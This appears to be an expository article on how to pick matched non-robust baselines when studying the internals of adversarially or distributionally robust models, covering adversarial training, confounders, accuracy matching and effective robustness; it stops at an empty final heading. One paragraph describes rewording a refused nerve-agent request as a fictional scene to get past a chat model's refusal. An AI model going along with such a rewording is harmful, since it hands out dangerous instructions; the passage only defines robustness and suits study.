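# Comparing robust and non-robust models when studying their internal mechanisms: how to choose matched baselines

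## Robust models, non-robust models and claims about what is inside them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, come from training on data. A model is robust if its performance holds up under a stated kind of change to its inputs, and non-robust if its performance falls sharply under that change. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, examine the insides of robust models to learn what makes them robust. But their findings may instead be due to the training data, the training objective, the size of the network or its accuracy. To separate these explanations, they need a matched baseline, which is a non-robust model that matches the robust one in everything that could explain the finding, except what the study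 is testing.

### Three kinds of robustness

A claim that a model is robust should specify which changes to its input it withstands. One such change produces an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately to make a model err. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, and it got 99.2% of them right. When they moved every pixel by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the network's error, accuracy fell to 6.4%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand such changes, got 98.8% of the clean digits right, 95.6% under this attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Photographs are harder to classify under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten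 classes, their robust network got only 45.8% right when the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. For the same limit, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a model that gets 75.28% right under a standard set of four attacks and 93.6% on clean pictures.

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training and test data, can occur without an attacker. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on five other image sets, including one of sketches. Models trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet's labels typically lost more than half their accuracy. Many models made with CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, kept much more of theirs.

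The third kind of robustness concerns chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a model declines to tell a user how to make a nerve agent, and the user then asks for a scene from a novel in which a chemist explains the same steps to an apprentice. The model is robust to this rewording if it declines again instead of writing out the steps. The change is hard to limit numerically, as one can with pixels, because the new request may share hardly any words with the old one. A model that is robust in one of these three senses is not necessarily robust in another.

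### Adversarial training

Most work on robustness to adversarial examples relies on adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed to raise its own loss as far as a set limit allows. (The loss is the number that measures how wrong an output is.) Mądry and colleagues write the aim as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L_{\text{worst}}(\theta,x,y)\,\big] \qquad\text{with}\qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

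Here $x$ is an input with correct label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\theta$ are the parameters, and $L$ is the loss. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed perturbations $\delta$, for instance those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, and $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest loss any of them can cause. The inner part, on the right, is a search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part, on the left, is a search for parameters that keep the average loss low under these worst-case perturbations. Ordinary training is the same formula with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

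Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so the training procedure approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit. It then computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, then updated the parameters on the perturbed picture. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures and found that it ended at very similar losses every time. This suggests that the approximation is good, though rare and much worse perturbations could still exist. Networks trained with a single large step instead learned to resist that step but had no robustness to PGD. In language models, which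 have no pixels, one can perturb the vectors into which the model converts each piece of text, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) does.

The procedure also affects the size and accuracy of the networks. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up predicting one class for every input, so robust networks tend to be large. They also tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. Across the CIFAR-10 models with this same limit, Bunzel reports an average loss of 7.59 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. Bunzel had to collect the ordinary models' accuracies separately, because papers on robust models rarely report them.

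### Robust and non-robust features

An influential account of why accuracy and robustness pull apart comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, for them, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture is. Take two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

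$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy problem with both sorts of feature. The figures used here come from *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). Each input consists of 101 numbers. The first equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other hundred is 0.3 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only about 62% of the time. The sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. If an attacker can change every number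 by up to 0.6, the hundred weak numbers can be shifted from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, plus the same noise, and the sign of their average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of the first number, so it still matches the label 95% of the time. In the terms of the definitions, the first number's agreement with the label drops from 0.9 to 0.3 but stays positive, while that of each weak number drops from 0.3 to −0.3.

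A model trained only for accuracy will therefore use the hundred weak features, while an adversarially trained model will rely on the single strong one and lose a few points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with these numbers, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Researchers disagree about how closely real data resemble this toy example. For photographs, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives the texture of a dog's nose as an example of a non-robust feature and the shape of the whole dog as an example of a robust one.

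Ilyas and colleagues also looked for non-robust features in real images. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a class at random, altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it accordingly. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "truck" for a frog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the normal test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures from one class were altered and relabelled to the same new class, such as "truck" for every frog, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have carried patterns that correlate with the classes in normal pictures.

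This does not show that every adversarial example exploits non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every one does. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes the stronger claim in its title and extends the question from supervised learning to self-supervised learning, which does not use labels.

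### Tools for looking inside

Studies of a network's internal mechanisms start from its activations, the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model that interpretability researchers often use, passes 768 such numbers from layer to layer for each token, or piece of text.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of a network's input, such as whether a picture contains a flower, from the network's activation vectors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes probing as a standard way to determine whether a model represents a given concept. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the layer, but the network may not use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats probes as useful clues but not yet as explanations.

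Activations are harder to read because a single component often doesn't stand for one feature. This happens through superposition, in which a network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so an active feature also produces a weak signal for others. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. Seventy of the features were non-robust, with a much smaller amplitude than the rest. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, while ordinary training with sufficiently rare features made it drop none. The result is clear, but it comes from a toy model in which Elimadi chose the fragile features in advance and made them fragile by shrinking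 them.

In real networks nobody has such a list. Researchers try to produce one with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. For GPT-2 Small, Elimadi trained SAEs with 12,288 features for the model's 768 dimensions, and about 32 features were active on an average token. The rewritten activations lose some of the original information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The features may also be wrong. In tests with known true features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAEs learned directions that differed substantially from the true ones, and that linear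 probes also deteriorated as superposition grew.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. One well-studied behaviour is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections on Elimadi's count, and the question is how few of them suffice. One keeps the chosen connections as they are, replaces everything outside the circuit with the values it takes on a corrupted prompt, here one with the names swapped, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right name. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives:

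$$F=\frac{Y(\text{circuit})-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

If the preference $Y$ is 3 in the intact model, −3 in the fully corrupted one and 2.4 when only the circuit is intact, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 90%. Other papers replace the activations outside the circuit differently; *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses average activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices, so a faithfulness percentage means little unless the procedure is also reported.

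Measures of representational similarity compare whole layers. One feeds the same inputs to two models, collects the activations in two matrices $R$ and $R'$ with one row per input, centres the columns and computes a score. The most common one is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^{\top}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top}R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^{\top}R'\rVert_F}$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations leaves it unchanged. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, used CKA and three other measures to test the claim that networks robust to adversarial examples develop similar internal representations. The claim held on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet,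 only one of the four measures rose significantly with robustness when the models were given ordinary images.

### What a finding in one model leaves open

Each of these tools will return a result when a researcher applies it to a robust model, but the result may have nothing to do with robustness. It may not even depend on training, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows. Ilyas and colleagues guarded against this problem in a further experiment. They used an adversarially trained network to rewrite the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features this network used were still informative. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with considerable robustness to adversarial examples. To check whether any such rewriting would have had this effect, they repeated it with an ordinary network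 in place of the robust one. Training on those pictures gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

Many claims about the internals of robust models lack a step like this. Suppose a researcher probes the last layer of an adversarially trained network that classifies photographs of ten kinds of animal. She finds a direction that detects eyes and concludes that adversarial training makes networks robust by making them detect eyes. A colleague then trains a second network of the same design on the same photographs, without adversarial training. It gets almost everything wrong under attack, but its last layer detects eyes just as well. Both networks learned to detect eyes because nearly all the photographs show them, and eyes help to distinguish animals with or without an attack. The robust network may still use the detector more, but the presence of the detector cannot explain why only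 one network is robust. If the colleague had instead downloaded a non-robust network trained on cars and lorries, he would have found no eye detector, and the comparison would have seemed to confirm the claim. But the two networks would have differed in their training photographs as well as their robustness, and the photographs, a confounder, would have caused the whole difference in eye detection.

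## What the comparison model has to share with the robust one

How closely a comparison model has to match the robust one depends on what the researcher wants to claim. After finding some feature X in a robust model, she could claim that this model contains X, that robust models contain X and others do not, that the robustness training produced X, or that X produces the robustness. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

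### Four claims and the comparisons they need

The claim "this model contains X" needs no baseline. If a probe finds an eye detector in an adversarially trained network, and further tests confirm that it responds to eyes rather than to dark circles in general, the claim holds regardless of what other networks contain. Researchers need a non-robust model only when they use robustness to explain what they found, or generalize from one robust model to robust models as a class.

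The claim that robust models contain X and others do not is about two populations, so testing it requires several models of each kind. These should vary in architecture and training data, because a pattern that holds only within one architecture or data set supports a narrower claim. A single non-robust model with X refutes the strict version. The claim can be useful even if X does nothing for robustness. For example, Crabbé and colleagues suggest looking for outlier features, components of the activation vector that are far larger than average, to judge how well a model will cope with a distribution shift before the shifted data are available. This use requires only that outlier features and robustness also occur together in new models, whatever the reason.

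"Robustness training produced X" is a causal claim about the training procedure. It needs a strictly matched baseline because the researcher has to know what the same network would have looked like without that training.

To show that X produces the robustness, a researcher has to change X itself, for instance by removing it from the robust model, and see whether the robustness changes too. Comparing finished models cannot establish this, but it can provide evidence against it. A non-robust model with X shows that X is not enough for robustness, and a robust model without X shows that X is not necessary.

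In practice, one of the last two claims can be true without the other, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. To make a model metamer, an algorithm adjusts a noise image until it produces nearly the same activations as a chosen photograph at some stage of a network. If people cannot recognise the object in the metamer, the network treats two images as equivalent even though people see them as different. Metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks were mostly unrecognisable. They were significantly more recognisable for all five adversarially trained vision networks that the team compared with ordinary ones, so the training did produce this property.

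The recognisability of a model's metamers probably has little to do with robustness itself. Across 26 vision models, recognisability and robustness to adversarial examples had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between the adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099), though a sample this small could miss a weak relationship. Feather and colleagues also tested two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier, that were about equally robust, and one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

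### Possible confounders

Networks with different architectures can differ in X for reasons unrelated to robustness, including small details of their design. Two research groups had reported that transformers, which relate patches of a picture to one another, are more robust than convolutional networks, which slide small filters across it. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these comparisons used a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters and a transformer with about 86 million, and that the training data, training length and augmentation also differed. They chose two networks of similar size and trained both adversarially. The transformer still did better under a 100-step PGD attack, with 40.32% correct compared with 32.26%. They then replaced the convolutional network's activation function, the nonlinear function its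 units apply, with the smoother one used in the transformer. The convolutional network's accuracy under attack rose to 40.27%. A researcher who had compared the two networks before this change and found X only in the transformer might have concluded that X explained the gap, even though changing the activation function can close it.

Augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures to keep a network from memorising them, had an even larger effect. Bai and colleagues also attacked ordinarily trained versions of both networks by pasting four textured patches over at most a tenth of each picture. The transformer classified 47.7% of the pictures correctly and the convolutional network 19.7%. But the transformer's usual training recipe included three strong augmentations that the convolutional network's recipe lacked. The convolutional network reached 49.1%, more than the transformer,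 when it was trained with one of the three, CutMix, which mixes patches from different pictures. With a second augmentation, it reached 52.4%.

The starting weights matter because networks that begin from different random weights can develop different features even if everything else is equal. If the robust model began as a pretrained network, it also inherited features from that network. A baseline that started from other weights may lack those features for reasons unrelated to robustness.

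Training data can differ in content, amount and order. Order matters because each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so Elimadi gave every GPT-2 model the same text in the same order. In work on distribution shift, the content of the data is often the treatment, so the baseline cannot share it, but the researcher can still match the amount of data and the objective.

CLIP models learn from captions and ordinary classifiers learn from labels, so the two differ in their objective (the quantity that training minimises) as well as their robustness, and usually in their training pictures too. To separate these differences, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues assembled ImageNet-Captions, in which the same pictures have both captions and labels (*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, 2022).

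The number of updates and the amount of compute cannot both be equal if only one model undergoes adversarial training. An ordinary update takes one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes how the loss changes with the parameters. An attack with $K$ steps adds about $K$ passes of each kind:

$$\frac{\text{compute per adversarial update}}{\text{compute per ordinary update}}\approx K+1$$

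Adversarial training with a ten-step attack uses about eleven times as much compute per update as standard training, so a baseline can't match the robust model in both updates and compute. Matching updates is the better default, because the extra passes search for perturbations and don't change the parameters. A second baseline with longer training can show whether a property of the robust model simply takes more updates to appear.

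Ordinary accuracy is a confounder because adversarial training usually lowers it, and a less accurate model may have fewer or weaker features for that reason alone. With distribution shift, accuracy also distorts the measurement of robustness, since models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on shifted versions of it. Fang and colleagues therefore use effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what reference models of the same ordinary accuracy achieve. If reference models with 75% on ImageNet get 63% on a shifted set, and a new model with 75% gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points. This corrects the robustness score for accuracy, but not the measurement of X.

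### Types of baseline

The most direct baseline starts from the same weights as the robust model and is trained the same way, but without the robustness treatment. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) comes close. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were trained with the same settings as its adversarial ones, except for the perturbations, and used far fewer features shared by several classes. With such a baseline, differences in architecture, data, augmentation and number of updates cannot explain the result. The comparison cannot isolate which part of the treatment was responsible, because an adversarially trained network also sees altered images throughout training.

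To test whether the adversarial direction of the perturbations matters, researchers can train a control model on perturbations of the same size in random directions. Feather and colleagues trained networks this way. It did not make the metamers more recognisable in the way adversarial training did, so exposure to slightly altered images cannot explain the effect. The compute still differs, however, because random perturbations don't require a search.

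A dose series consists of several models that differ only in how strongly the robustness training was applied. A difference between two models may be an accident of those two training runs, but an accidental difference is unlikely to grow steadily with the dose. Elimadi trained six adversarial versions of GPT-2 Small, combining three perturbation sizes with two weights for the adversarial part of the loss. However, the training's other effects can also grow with the dose. In these six models, performance on the task of completing a date with a later year fell as robustness rose. A trend in an internal property across the same models could therefore reflect the decline in that skill.

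An untrained model has the same architecture but random weights. If the researcher's tool finds X there too, then X comes from the architecture, the inputs or the tool, not from training. This baseline takes almost no extra work. Automated interpretability scores for transformers have already failed this test.

The remaining type is a non-robust model that has the suspected confounder. It is the most useful type when nobody can retrain the robust models without the treatment.

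### An example with invented counts

Suppose a researcher looks for X in each of 24 image models. Twelve are robust to a distribution shift and learned from captions. The other twelve are non-robust and learned from labels.

| | Has X | Lacks X |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, learned from captions | 12 | 0 |
| Non-robust, learned from labels | 0 | 12 |

All the robust models have X and learned from captions, while the non-robust models did neither. X may be part of robustness, or models may acquire X when they learn from captions, whether or not they become robust. Both explanations predict exactly these counts. Testing another hundred models of the same two kinds would not help, because the explanations differ only in what they predict for models that learned from captions without becoming robust, or became robust without captions.

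The researcher then checks three non-robust models that were trained on captions. All three have X, which suggests that X comes from training on captions and not from robustness.

| | Has X | Lacks X |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, learned from captions | 12 | 0 |
| Non-robust, learned from captions | 3 | 0 |
| Non-robust, learned from labels | 0 | 12 |

The caption explanation now fits all 27 models. Some non-robust models have X, so X is not enough to make a model robust. The correlation between X and robustness barely shows this, falling only from 1 to 0.8, because the 24 original models still make up most of the sample. To see it, one has to compare robust and non-robust models within the caption group, where X is equally common in both.

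X could still be necessary for robustness, since all twelve robust models have it. Testing this would require robust models that learned without captions, and the table contains none. The researcher should also check where the three new models came from. If one team trained all three on one small data set, they are closer to one observation than three, and something else about that data set may have produced X. Crabbé and colleagues found a real example of this pattern. Some non-robust CLIP models represented about as many distinct concepts as robust ones, although outlier features appeared only in robust models.

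### Matching on accuracy

A researcher can fix the architecture, data, objective and number of updates before training starts, but not accuracy, because robustness training changes it. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses small causal diagrams to show when holding a variable constant removes a bias and when it creates one. A common cause of robustness training and the internal property being studied should be held constant. For example, if developers tend to choose larger networks for adversarial training, and larger networks also tend to have that property, the two models should be the same size.

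Accuracy is instead a possible link in the causal chain between the treatment and the finding:

$$\text{robustness training}\ \rightarrow\ \text{lower accuracy}\ \rightarrow\ \text{change in X}$$

If adversarial training changes a network's internals partly by lowering its accuracy, holding accuracy constant removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. Suppose an ordinary network has 95% clean accuracy and 1,000 detectable features. A network of the same design, adversarially trained for the same number of updates, has 87% accuracy and 700 features. A copy of the ordinary network, stopped early at 87% accuracy, has 800 features. The adversarially trained network then has 300 fewer features than the ordinary one at equal updates, but 100 fewer at equal accuracy.

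Adversarial training reduced the number of features by 300, including any reduction caused by lower accuracy. The figure of 100 is the difference in feature count between the robust network and a non-robust one that does the ordinary task equally well. An engineer deciding whether to train adversarially would want the first figure, while a theorist who suspects that the robust network has fewer features only because it is less accurate would want the second.

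It would be wrong, though, to read the 100 as the part of the effect that bypasses accuracy. The early-stopped network has low accuracy because its training is unfinished, while the adversarial network completed its training. Unfinished networks may have fewer features for reasons of their own. Cinelli and colleagues describe this structure too:

$$\text{robustness training}\ \rightarrow\ \text{accuracy}\ \leftarrow\ \text{stage of training}\ \rightarrow\ \text{X}$$

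The stage of training is initially unrelated to the treatment. The two become related when the researcher selects only models with 87% accuracy, because the ordinary models at that accuracy haven't finished training. Matching on accuracy therefore introduces a new confounder. She could lower the ordinary network's accuracy another way, such as by training it on less data, and check whether the difference is still about 100. Each method has its own side effects, so agreement between them would provide some reassurance.

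Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that two models match in other respects. Bai and colleagues' two ordinary networks had clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%, but their accuracies under the patch attack differed by 28 percentage points.

It helps to report comparisons at both equal updates and equal accuracy. If X differs by a similar amount in both, accuracy is an unlikely explanation. If the difference disappears at equal accuracy, the training may still have produced X, but X may be common to less accurate networks in general. Cinelli and colleagues warn against a blanket rule about which variables to hold constant, because controlling for a consequence of the treatment is sometimes harmless, and controlling for a variable that precedes it sometimes isn't. Researchers therefore have to draw a causal diagram for their own case.

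Circuit studies need to match models on competence to some extent, because a model that cannot do a task has no circuit for it. The drawbacks of matching are small when the treatment barely affects the task. For example, the ordinary and robust GPT-2 models that Elimadi compared both chose the right name in over 99% of prompts. On the date task, the robust model scored only 0.442, compared with 0.671 for the ordinary one, so Elimadi treats its smaller number of active features on that task as a possible sign of weaker behaviour.

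### When no exact match is available

Exact matches are often unattainable. Bai and colleagues could not find one training recipe that suited both their convolutional network and their transformer. Adversarial training of the convolutional network collapsed when they used the transformer's optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. When they instead trained the transformer with the convolutional network's recipe, its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points and its accuracy under the 100-step attack fell by 8.4. Sometimes the training data are also unavailable. OpenAI has not released the 400 million pictures and captions used to train its original CLIP models, so outside researchers cannot train an exact match for one.

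But an imperfect match spoils a comparison only if the mismatch can account for X. Using several baselines with different mismatches can make this unlikely. Suppose X occurs in a large adversarially trained network whose developers used heavy augmentation. One non-robust baseline has the same size and training length but no augmentation, another has the same augmentation and training length but is half the size, and a third has the same size and augmentation but was trained for half as long. If all three lack X, no single mismatch can explain why. Each baseline could lack X because of its own mismatch, but the absence of adversarial training explains all three results at once. If any baseline has X, adversarial training is not necessary for it, and that baseline's mismatch hardly matters.

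Adding more baselines does not fix a flaw that all of them share. The non-robust models of Crabbé and colleagues differed in architecture and objective, but all were trained only on ImageNet, whereas the robust models with outlier features had typically been trained on much larger and more varied datasets. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that such datasets may produce both the outlier features and the robustness. Testing this with another baseline would require a non-robust model trained on a large, varied dataset, but no such model exists if such datasets always make models robust to these shifts.

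## Checking that one model is robust and the other is not

Models are labeled "robust" or "non-robust" based on measurements, and a wrong label invalidates a comparison even if the two models match in everything else. If the baseline is as robust as the other model, or if neither is robust, a difference between their internals is not evidence about robustness.

Knowing how a model was trained is no substitute for measuring its robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which introduced effective robustness, found that most of the accurate ImageNet models that did clearly better than expected on shifted data had been trained on far more data than usual. But some models trained on extra data did no better than expected.

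### Accuracy beyond what reference models achieve

For distribution shift, the expected accuracy comes from reference models, usually classifiers trained on ImageNet. If one plots their accuracy on shifted data against their ImageNet accuracy, the points tend to lie along a curve. They lie close to a straight line if one first converts each accuracy $a$ to its logit, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

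$$\operatorname{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 76% has 1.153 and 90% has 2.197. If the fitted line has slope $w$ and intercept $b$, the expected accuracy $\beta$ and the effective robustness $\rho$ of a model $f$ are

$$\beta(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,\operatorname{logit}(a)+b)}} \qquad\qquad \rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

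In the first version of their paper, Crabbé and colleagues used a line with slope 0.76 and intercept −1.49, which fitted their reference models closely (r = 0.99). For a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet (a logit of 1.153), the line gives 0.76 × 1.153 − 1.49 = −0.61, which converts back to an accuracy of about 35%. If the model gets 55% on the shifted sets, its effective robustness is about 20 percentage points.

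The ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy is a simpler measure, but it rises with ordinary accuracy even among models that lie exactly on the line. The first three models in this table do no better than expected, yet their ratios range from 0.39 to 0.61.

| ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Ratio | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 76% | 35% | 0.46 | 0 |
| 90% | 54% | 0.61 | 0 |
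| 76% | 55% | 0.72 | 20 points |

Crabbé and colleagues report both the ratio and effective robustness and draw similar conclusions from them, but the two measures can disagree about a single model. The first version of their paper includes an image model, trained without a text encoder, that has 35% accuracy on ImageNet and an effective robustness of 4 points. On this line, it would score about 16% on the shifted sets, a ratio of 0.47, which is almost the same as for the unremarkable 76% model. The ratio therefore places it with the non-robust models, although it is slightly robust by effective robustness. The model has no outlier features, so it is an example of robustness without them only if effective robustness is the measure used.

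Fitting the line well requires reference models with a wide range of accuracies. Researchers commonly get these by training the same network on random fractions of the training set. Fang and colleagues note from earlier work that this changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. So a researcher who trains a non-robust baseline on less data, to match a robust model's lower accuracy, can expect it to stay on the line.

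Shifted test sets also need to be chosen with care, because some are unfair to particular baselines. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) lists accuracies for an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and for a CLIP model of nearly the same design. The ordinary network gets 76.1% on ImageNet and the CLIP model 59.9%. On the five shifted sets that Crabbé and colleagues used, the CLIP model does better, averaging 42.2% to the ordinary network's 31.3%. But one of the five, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, and the ordinary ResNet-50 gets only 0.8% of them right. Without ImageNet-A, the averages are 47.1% and 38.9%, and the CLIP model's lead shrinks from 11 points to 8.

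### The choice of reference data

Effective robustness depends on which data count as ordinary. Researchers usually use ImageNet, although most CLIP models were not trained on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested a different choice by comparing 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned pictures. Their shifted data were ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set.

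When ImageNet was the ordinary test, the CLIP models lay mostly above the line for ImageNet models and so appeared more robust, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the test set was drawn from YFCC. This happened because a model usually does worse on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts low accuracy on the shifted data too, and the model easily exceeds it.

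To avoid favouring either group, Shi and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests at once:

$$\beta(a_1,a_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1\operatorname{logit}(a_1)+w_2\operatorname{logit}(a_2)+b)}}$$

The effective robustness of the YFCC models, averaged over four shifted sets, fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For CLIP models trained on 15 million pictures from LAION, a larger collection of captioned images from the web, the average fell from 5.96 points to zero. These small averages are less surprising because the models had helped to determine the fit. The team also tested CLIP models that others had trained on LAION and that played no part in the fit. Their average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

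These CLIP models still lose much less accuracy than ImageNet models do when the pictures change from ImageNet photographs to drawings. The result shows that two ordinary accuracies are enough to predict most of this advantage. But a LAION-trained model does well on a LAION test because of its training data, so holding that accuracy constant may remove part of the data's effect. Matching on accuracy after adversarial training has the same problem.

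Most CLIP models can therefore be called robust to the shift from ImageNet to these test sets, compared with models trained on ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues restrict their analysis to this sense of robustness after discussing Shi and colleagues' result. The calculation with two ordinary tests gives little support to the stronger claim that CLIP models cope better with unfamiliar data in general. It also can't settle the matter for OpenAI's original CLIP models, because it requires a test set that matches their unreleased training data.

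### Test images that resemble the training data

Whether a test set is a distribution shift for a model depends on the model's training data. Sketches are a distribution shift for a model trained on ImageNet, but a training set of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web probably includes many of them.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found that 3.1% of the pictures in the standard sketch test had near duplicates in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of the sketches correctly when its training data contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

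This correlation does not prove that the similar pictures caused the success, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn. So the team removed the similar pictures and trained again. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using the cosine similarity $s$ between the vectors that a CLIP image encoder produces. They then deleted every LAION picture $x$ for which

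$$s(t,x)\;>\;\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

After this, the closest remaining LAION picture was no more similar to a test image than the closest ImageNet picture was. CLIP models trained on the reduced data lost some accuracy on some tests but still did well overall. Close resemblance to individual test images therefore does not fully explain CLIP's results.

This procedure deletes a sketch of a violin that closely resembles a test sketch, but it still keeps thousands of other sketches from which a model can learn what drawings look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removes the whole style instead. It trains a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as drawings, and uses it to extract 57 million natural images from LAION-400M. CLIP models trained only on these images did significantly worse on renditions, which suggests that much of CLIP's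 apparent ability to generalise to drawings comes from training on drawings.

CLIP models are still robust in the sense that their accuracy holds up when they are tested on sketches instead of photographs, but having sketches in their training data changes how to explain the features found inside them. Suppose a researcher finds a feature for pencil outlines in a CLIP model but not in an ImageNet classifier. The CLIP model may have learned it simply because it was trained on sketches, as any model that had to classify them would. To find a mechanism that copes with unfamiliar styles, the researcher needs to test both models on a style that neither has seen, which is hard to guarantee with web-scale data.

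### Robust to one change and not to another

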